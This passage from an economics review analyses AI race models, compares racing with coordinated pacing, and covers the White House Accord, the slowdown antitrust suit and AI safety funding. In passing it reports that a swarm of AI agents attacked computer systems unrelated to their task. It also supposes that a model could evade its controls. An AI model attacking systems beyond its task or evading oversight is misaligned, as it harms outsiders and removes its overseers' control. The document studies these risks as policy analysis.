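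A lab that slows down alone also removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing together. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.3 percent. Gan calls this threshold the lab's hurdle:

hurdle = N·r + (N − 1)·κ·π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. The strength of the contest, κ (kappa), determines how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

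### How much is due to the contest

Two things raise a competing lab's hurdle above the industry's 0.25 percent. The hazard externality adds 0.5 percentage points, because the lab ignores the damage it may do to its rivals' businesses. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points. To see how each affects risk, Gan removes them separately:

| | Hurdle, per month | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
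|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Without the contest, a lottery decides who gets the prize. Without the externality, each lab behaves as if it bore all the harm its research could do to the industry.

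Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91 percent of the gap between competition and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls by 42 points, and removing the contest then lowers it by only the remaining 27, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much hazard reduction to make up for any private loss from delay, including lost ground in the contest.

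Gan therefore reports the average of both orders, and repeats the calculation for a takeoff that is less dangerous at full speed:

| Contest's share of the gap | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Removed after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the hazard externality explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does. So whether policy should aim mainly at the prize or at liability for harm depends on how dangerous AI is.

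### More labs

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas each lab added to Gan's model brings its own compute. Adding labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given pace, and each lab contributes an equal share of it.

| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
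| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With four labs, each puts everything except its 5 percent safety share into capability research, so a fifth lab makes no difference.

It may be more realistic to assume that each additional lab adds its own danger. Under this assumption, a lab's incentive to speed up is strongest with three labs. It weakens with more because the prize is divided among more labs, while the danger from each lab's own research stays the same. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan considers, because more systems could cause a catastrophe.

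### One careful lab

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is only 27 percent as large as the drop when the rule binds all three.

The rivals slow down because the careful lab has effectively left the race: it finishes about four years after them and has roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. With two serious contenders instead of three, a month's head start is worth about 2.25 percent of a lab's expected payoff instead of 2.5 percent.

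This supports AI companies' complaint that slowing down alone would lose them their position and do limited good. In this model, one company's restraint still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is a large reduction, but a company that cared only about its expected payoff would not choose it. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold in the model either, because each could gain by breaking it and the others could not respond.

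### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that labs would also adopt the coordinated pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. All labs would then be equally advanced, and none could get ahead by doing more research. Each lab's research would move every lab closer to the finish and increase the danger to everyone in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh progress against danger as the whole industry does.

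The result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. If they publish after a delay, each lab gets a head start for that long, and any research they keep secret still gives them a reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors and people who want to misuse them, and the model includes neither group.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a more limited version in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Companies would have to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research and publish the results. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors, so regulators would not need to decide which research counts as safety research.

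### More compute for safety

Requiring more safety research helps less than it seems to if labs can still choose their speed. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 46 percent if capability research stayed at 50 percent of compute. But greater safety makes another month of delay less valuable, so the labs speed up. Gan finds that they put the remaining 75 percent of their compute into capability research, which leaves the chance of catastrophe at 53.6 percent. The chance is 4.1 percent with the same safety share under a common rule.

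The model probably exaggerates this response. Labs that use 25 percent of their compute for safety and 75 percent for capability have none left for customers. They can do this in the model because they earn nothing until the takeoff ends, whereas real companies need revenue to pay for their chips.

The AI Futures Project would limit speed as well. Its example reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A direct calculation with Gan's equations gives a 33-month takeoff and about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, if none of the safety research also makes AI more capable. The safety share is the same as in the 53.6 percent case, so the whole difference comes from the limit on capability research.

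### Slowing down by a year

The common rule delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that if US companies stopped, China would take about a year to catch up. A rule covering only US companies might therefore last only about a year before the government let them speed up again.

With a maximum delay of 12 months, Gan's best common rule puts 7.7 percent of compute into capability research and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. This is well below 75 percent, but it loses most of the benefit of the 69-month path.

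A one-year delay could reduce the risk much more if labs also used the year for safety research. In Gan's companion paper, a single lab first devotes all its compute to safety, then follows the full-speed path a year late while still putting all its spare compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the main scenario. But customers get nothing for two years and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. A competing lab would be very unlikely to choose this unless a rule also bound its rivals.

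### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that build frontier models agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
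- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary, though its text says the measures could later become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding," while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a prominent advocate of slowing AI development, called it only "a start." The companies have since set a December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

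Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Each lab gains as much from speed as before, so its hurdle is still 8.3 percent. Turning the four layers into law would not change that. The accord might still reduce risk by getting companies to do more or better safety research, but they would respond by speeding up, which would cancel part of the reduction. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, for example, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent at the old pace but only to 66 percent once the labs had sped up.

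This conclusion depends on treating audits only as a source of extra safety, but a real audit could also cause delay. If an auditor found that an AI model had been evading its controls, the board committee would have to make sure the company fixed the problem, which could hold up the next AI model by months. Gan's model doesn't include such discoveries, and Gan says it cannot show how well the oversight itself would work.

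The auditors could also help enforce a limit on speed if the companies or the government later agreed on one. The AI Futures Project expects independent auditors with extensive access to check how companies divide their compute, and under the accord companies will already have hired outside auditors. But an agreement among competitors to do less research could raise antitrust problems. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish such an agreement from price-fixing, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

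### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the three companies come from an example in the AI Futures Project's proposals. The writers say they are highly uncertain and give the numbers "for the sake of example." They also guess that independent assessors with the power to limit each company's risk could reduce the chance of an AI takeover to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

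Gan uses the 40 percent to estimate how productive safety research is, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would reduce risk by the same amount. One of the model's most important numbers therefore comes from applying a guess about one policy to another. In the companion paper, Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. If that productivity were a quarter lower, competing labs would devote everything except their safety share to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89 percent. Under the common rule it would be 7.4 percent, so the gap would be even wider.

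The strength of the contest is also not an estimate from data. Gan assumes that competing labs put half their compute into capability research, and then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The results are sensitive to this number:

| Strength of the contest | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
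| Main scenario | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice as strong | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

This method attributes all of the labs' hurry to the contest, except what comes from discounting and the hazard externality. Some of the hurry could instead come from fear of China, pressure from investors, or disagreement about the danger. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their compute into capability research even if speed did not help them win anything. Executives who believe the risk is 10 percent would therefore race just as hard without a prize. Removing the contest would not slow them to the pace in Gan's table, but better evidence about the danger might.

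If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. The same danger is then packed into fewer months, so delay adds more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by going either almost as slowly or as fast as possible. This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of the takeoff range from 9 to 18 months. Gan handles shorter takeoffs by keeping κ at its original value:

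| Full-speed takeoff | Compute for capability research, competing labs | Chance of catastrophe, competing labs | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 77% | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 95% | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 66% | 3.8% |

In this test, labs still go much faster under competition than under the common rule, but the assumption that they would race at exactly half their capacity does not hold.

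### Where the extra months go

The finding that the gap is large is more reliable than the 69-month figure. That figure assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months for almost six years, reaching about 2,900 times its starting level. Investors might not pay for that much compute while new models arrived so slowly.

Labs that follow the common rule also spend almost all the extra time on relatively weak systems. Gan's equations imply that these labs take about 64 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and less than 5 months to cover the second half, where most of the danger is. Competing labs cover the second half in 3 months, so fewer than 2 of the 51 months of delay come in that half.

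The low risk under the common rule therefore depends on safety knowledge from weaker systems working equally well on stronger ones. Some of it might not, since a method for detecting deception in one model could fail on a model that is much better at deceiving. The AI Futures Project makes a related objection, that fixed compute shares slow AI mostly at low levels of capability, when time is less valuable. The same delay could be more useful under a rule that became stricter as AI became more capable.

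### What a planner would change

Gan's common rule is the choice of a coordinated industry, which counts only the labs' own future profits. The size of those profits makes no difference, since delay and catastrophe both take away a percentage of them. A planner would also count people who have something to lose whether or not advanced AI ever arrives, including their lives and present incomes. Delay does not reduce the value of these things, but a catastrophe would destroy them. The planner's hurdle is therefore lower:

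hurdle = r · (value that depends on AI arriving) / (everything a catastrophe would destroy)

If half of what a catastrophe would destroy depends on AI arriving, the hurdle is 0.125 percent a month instead of 0.25. The takeoff then lasts about 78 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4.3 percent. Under this assumption, Gan's benchmark is too fast and slightly understates the safety gap.

Benefits to outsiders could push the planner the other way. In Bostrom's simplest case, people now alive have 40 years left on average, equivalent to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, and successful AI would greatly extend their lives. If nearly all the value of the future depended on surviving until AI arrived, that death rate would raise the planner's hurdle to about 0.46 percent a month. The takeoff would then last about 61 months, with about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers'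 interests are harder to judge, because a slower takeoff leaves more compute to serve them but makes them wait longer for better models.

With a full-speed risk of 75 percent, all these planners would go far more slowly than competing labs. But even a planner who cared only about survival could not bring the chance of catastrophe below about 2.7 percent by slowing capability research alone, because the first systems of the takeoff are already in use and are dangerous before safety researchers have had time to learn anything. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would lower that minimum to about 1.7 percent.

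## Fudenberg and Koh: when two competing firms slow down without being made to

Gan's labs choose only once, so a promise to slow down would not hold. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that such firms may keep AI development at a safe pace without a regulator or a binding agreement, even if each cares only about its own profit. They can do so only if a disaster is likely enough to threaten those profits, and even then they may end up racing.

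### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. At any moment they can handle AI up to a certain capability, called the safety threshold. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm is above this threshold. The hazard rate depends only on how far above it the leader is, so the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

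A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = e^(α · own capability − β · rival's capability)

Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm goes at full speed whatever happens. When two pacing firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance at speed g, as fast as safety does. If they are a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it.

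### The cutoff between racing and pacing

Suppose two level firms are on the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above it. If both pace forever, their profits grow at rate g(α−β). If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α−β, but a disaster could end them at any time. A profit that grows at rate x, discounted at rate r, is worth 1/(r − x) times this year's profit, and the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. So, in years of current profit,

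value of pacing = 1 / [r − g(α−β)]

value of racing = 1 / [r + λ − (α−β)]

These are equal when

λ = (1−g)(α−β)

The right side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. Pacing is worth more than racing if the hazard exceeds this growth. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

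Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 12 percent and lowers its rival's by 8 percent, that safety advances at half of racing speed, and that firms discount the future at 15 percent a year. Profits grow by 4 percent a year if both firms race and by 2 percent if both pace. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is above 2 percent a year.

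Slowing down alone costs more. If a leader paces while its rival races, its own progress adds 6 percent a year to its profit and its rival's progress takes away 8. Its profit shrinks by 2 percent a year instead of growing by 4, a loss of 6 points. This gives the second cutoff in the model, (1−g)α. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Chance of disaster within 10 years if both race | Equilibrium strategies |
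|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 7.7 years of profit | 8.3 | 10% | Racing only |
| 4% a year | 7.7 | 6.7 | 33% | Racing and pacing |
| 8% a year | 7.7 | 5.3 | 55% | Pacing only |

When the hazard is below 2 percent, firms choose a path that is certain to end in disaster, because most of the profits they would lose are far in the future. Neither firm could be held to a slower pace, because in the first row a firm that races from the threshold earns at least 8.3 years of profit whatever its rival does.

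Between 2 and 6 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. If the leader slows down and its rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5 percent. If the rival would instead pace once it caught up, slowing down would be the leader's best choice, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

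Above 6 percent, it is no longer credible that a firm would always race, because whichever firm got ahead would want to slow down.

Firms can still be unsafe under "pacing only". Firms following the pacing strategy race forever if they start too far above the threshold, because waiting for safety would take too long. In the example, two level firms wait only if safety will catch up within about 2.9 years when the hazard is 4 percent, but they wait up to 5.6 years when it is 8 percent. Restraint that would have been profitable earlier can therefore become unprofitable once the firms are far enough ahead of safety.

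The cutoffs also rise in proportion to how strongly profits depend on capability. If α and β were ten times as large, racing would be the only equilibrium at any hazard below 20 percent a year and would remain an equilibrium up to 60 percent. Firms therefore tolerate more danger when a slightly better model wins many more customers.

### Safety progress and patience

A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety progress does too, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. If safety could advance almost as fast as the firms, racing might or might not disappear, depending on how danger begins.

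If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, racing disappears as safety progress gets faster, because the growth lost by pacing shrinks toward zero while the hazard stays the same. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm moves away from the threshold more slowly. The growth lost by pacing and the danger avoided by pacing then shrink together.

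The next table shows this for the same example, calculated directly from Fudenberg and Koh's equations. The last two columns give how much each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the threshold would have to add to the annual hazard.

| Speed of safety compared with racing | Pacing is an equilibrium above | Racing is an equilibrium below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 points | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 0.47 points | 1.6 points |
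| Almost 100% | 0.44 points | 1.3 points |

Faster safety therefore helps, but both cutoffs level off well above zero.

Patience matters only when danger builds up gradually. Suppose each year's worth of progress beyond the threshold adds 0.6 percentage points of hazard, and safety advances at half speed. With a 15 percent discount rate, the effective hazard is just over 2 percent, enough to sustain pacing. With a 25 percent rate, it is 1.3 percent, and the firms race. Impatient firms give little weight to the later years of a race, when most of the danger comes.

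### The threat of a future race

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. Both pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. The threat is credible below the second cutoff because racing is a firm's best reply to a racing rival there. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a wide range of profit functions, a credible threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. Economists usually explain price-fixing without a contract in the same way, with a price war as the threat instead of an AI race.

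Shared danger also protects a firm that pauses first, since its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date in any equilibrium. The calculation requires safety to advance at more than half of racing speed and firms to discount the future fairly heavily.

The threat weakens if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible to its rival only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead that its rival can never close. In the example with a constant hazard, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough:

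| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 1 year |
| 3% | 2.1 years |
| 4% | 5 years |
| 6% or more | Any lag |

These limits look generous because the example has slow growth. If everything happened ten times as fast, including the hazard, the first three limits would be about five weeks, eleven weeks and six months.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators see their internal models, because rivals would then learn sooner if a firm secretly sped up. They assume that undeployed models are harmless, so hidden progress affects only the race. If a firm's internal models could cause a disaster, early disclosure would have a second benefit that their analysis leaves out.

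### A coordinated industry can be more dangerous

If the two firms have to stay level, as they do under Gan's common rule, pacing gives them a higher joint profit than racing whenever the hazard exceeds 2 percent. At a hazard of 4 percent, racing reduces the value of both firms by 13 percent. Below 2 percent, firms kept level would race even if they were maximizing their joint profit, so rivalry adds no danger.

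But an industry that cared only about total profit might not keep the firms level. A direct calculation at a hazard of 3 percent gives a surprising result:

| Plan | Combined value, in years of one firm's current profit | Chance of disaster within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 15.4 | 0 |
| Both race | 14.3 | 26% |
| One firm paces, the other stops developing | 16.4 | 0 |
| One firm races, the other stops developing | 20.5 | 26% |

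The last plan is worth the most because a leader whose rival stands still earns profits that grow by 12 percent a year. No plan without danger is worth more than 16.4. A coordinated industry would therefore choose to take a risk that two competing firms could avoid by pacing. Coordination among developers can make AI less safe here, unlike in most of the earlier models, because it lets the industry create a dominant firm with more to gain from speed.

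This result depends on a profit function that lets the leader's advantage grow without limit. Fudenberg and Koh also find that sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing, despite the danger.

A planner would also count losses outside the firms. Suppose other people receive steady benefits worth ten times the firms' combined current profit, which a disaster would also end. With the same discount rate, the planner would prefer pacing to racing at any hazard above about 0.3 percent a year. Between 0.3 and 2 percent, there is no equilibrium in which both firms pace. Between 2 and 6 percent, both may pace, but only if each expects the other to. For a disaster that threatened everyone's life, ten times the firms' profit would be a very low estimate of the loss, and the planner's cutoff would be closer to zero.

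The planner would have no reason to go slower than the threshold, but only because Fudenberg and Koh assume that there is no danger below it and that everyone knows where it is. Real companies would have to judge where it lies, and a firm that wanted to go faster could claim that the threshold was higher than its rival thought.

Because g is fixed, the model also leaves out safety spending. If the firms could pay to raise g, they would have a reason to underspend. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would increase the value of each pacing firm by about 8 percent, so a firm that paid for the improvement alone would receive only half of the industry's gain.

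### The call to pace the frontier

AI companies began discussing this kind of restraint publicly in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, more than a thousand of their employees signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, though they did not ask for an immediate one.

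In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expects its rival to pace does better by pacing too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do. The difference matters for policy because someone has to change the payoffs to resolve a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in the middle region it may be enough to change expectations and make progress visible.

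Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He thinks that an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and proposes three steps:

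- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Besides checking compliance, evaluators who report on internal models could shorten the lag before rivals notice an acceleration. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shorter lag can make pacing an equilibrium even without the second step. The outside auditors in the White House Accord could do the same if they told rivals enough about each company's progress.

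Amodei's plan differs from the model's pacing strategy in which firms slow down. In the model, the leader waits and the follower catches up, so the lead disappears. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which suggests that they would all slow down and keep their places. In its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Under that arrangement, only the follower stops competing, and the leader keeps its lead.

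### Protection for incumbents

A slowdown that preserves everyone's place would benefit the company in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

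Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot settle this dispute, because its assumptions rule out what the critics fear. It has only two firms, so a slowdown cannot keep newcomers out. Development also costs nothing, so the firms never slow down just to save money. If racing instead used up more than about 15 percent of each firm's profit in the example, both would earn more by pacing even if AI were harmless. Training AI models is extremely expensive, so a company's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it considers AI dangerous.

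A slowdown could reduce the risk even if critics are right about the companies' motives. The difference between motive and effect is clearest when firms choose the pace themselves. The pace that maximizes their profit may not be slow enough for safety to keep up, and customers lose something either way.

### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four of those customers, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California and asked to represent all other paying subscribers. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly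 supported Amodei's proposals within hours. They also cite the July statement.

The legal risk was foreseeable. In June, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Lawfare* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic was then suggesting. Amodei wrote that companies would need the government's permission to coordinate their pace, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint uses both remarks.

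The plaintiffs do not object if each company decides separately to slow down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do roughly this. Each slows down because of what it sees its rival doing, without signing an agreement. US antitrust law generally punishes agreements between competitors, not similar decisions they reach independently, so this kind of restraint might be legal.

Pacing is hard to reach when racing is also an equilibrium, because each firm has to believe that the other will pace. The obvious way to create that belief is for one firm to say publicly that it will pace and for the other to answer. The plaintiffs present these statements as evidence of an agreement. A company that stayed silent to avoid a lawsuit would give its rivals less reason to expect restraint.

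Legislation would avoid the problem, because companies would not have to agree on a speed limit if the law set one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and broader rules for pacing the frontier. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a law would matter most where the hazard is high enough to worry a planner but too low for profit-seeking firms to slow down by themselves, however well they can monitor each other.

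## What is spent on AI safety now and where more could come from

A speed limit would give safety research more time, but how much gets done in that time depends on money and computing power. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies together spend roughly a few billion dollars a year on AI safety. In most cases, Jones recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, which is about $310 billion.

### Grants and public money

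In 2017, total spending on AI safety was about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. For 2024, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* gives a figure of just over $100 million. The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
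|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Others | about $30 million | about $50 million |

Many of these entries are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview, for example, doubles the growth in its total over the first half of the year. The definition of safety is also broad. The OpenAI Foundation's program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Part of the jump since 2024 probably comes from counting more kinds of grants.

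Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Adding the budgets of research groups would increase the double counting. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the safety nonprofit's 2025 commitments came mainly from funders already on the list.

Government spending is harder to total because it is spread across research councils, regulators and security agencies. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute now leads an international fund for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Canada's contribution is much smaller. The research organization CIFAR will support four projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

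### What companies spend

The most detailed company figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. The estimate relies on best-effort labels, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as a snapshot.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing makes it possible to turn this share into dollars. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent 48 percent as much on compute and infrastructure, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. Gan calculates from the same filing that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. If all of that 73 percent was research, safety compute cost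 roughly

$7.8 billion × 73% × 6% ≈ $340 million

in six months. The true figure is lower if free users and ordinary office work took up much of the 73 percent.

The compute share leaves out salaries, which may matter more. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share does not measure the company's whole safety effort. The share of staff who work on safety would be a useful second measure, but developers do not routinely publish it.

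OpenAI is larger, and its safety budget is not public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs in 2025 at $34 billion, based on press reports of an audited statement. If 6 percent of that had gone to safety work, OpenAI would have spent about $2 billion on it. Even if all AI companies together spent $5 billion a year on safety, their spending and the expected grants would come to about 2 percent of the $310 billion.

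### Safety work and product work

Any estimate of a company's safety spending depends on which projects count as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to cause harm and easier to sell. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons protects both the public and the company's reputation.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the figures. They would count any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capability research than too little, since a company facing a limit on such research would have a reason to relabel it.

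A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to label more of its work as safety research, so its press release could call a project safety research when an audit would classify it as capability research. In the example disclosure that Dean and Larsen use to illustrate their categories, 4 percent of compute goes to research with little effect on capabilities and another 4 percent to filters against misuse. Counting the filters as safety work raises the safety share from 4 percent to 8 percent.

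It is easier to check how much compute a company uses than what it uses the compute for. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error in a disclosure to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be as large as the whole share Anthropic devotes to safety.

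### Why low spending does not prove that competition is to blame

The difference between a few billion dollars and $310 billion is a doubtful measure of the safety gap, because 1 percent of GDP is a doubtful benchmark. With consistent units, optimal spending is zero in Jones's baseline, and by that standard the world already spends too much. Someone who expects a 5 or 10 percent risk within ten years would want to spend far more than 1 percent of GDP.

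Even with an agreed benchmark, a shortfall could have several causes:

| Possible cause of low spending | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Developers think the risk is low | They would still spend little if they had no rivals |
| There are few useful projects | Extra money would go unspent or pay for weaker work |
| Governments do not fund a public good | Even a monopoly would spend too little |
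| Developers fear losing to rivals | They would spend more if rivals had to do the same |

A developer who cares about safety but puts the risk at 2 percent can spend as little on it as a reckless one, because in the corrected version of Jones's model safety spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. By the earlier calculation, which includes no rivals, a company worth $1 trillion that counted only its own losses would gain a fifth of a cent from its first dollar of safety spending.

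The evidence is mixed on whether there are enough useful projects to fund. Funders that expect to triple their giving in a year presumably think there are projects worth funding. But the OpenAI Foundation has two people to give away $250 million, so the shortage may be of people who can find and judge projects.

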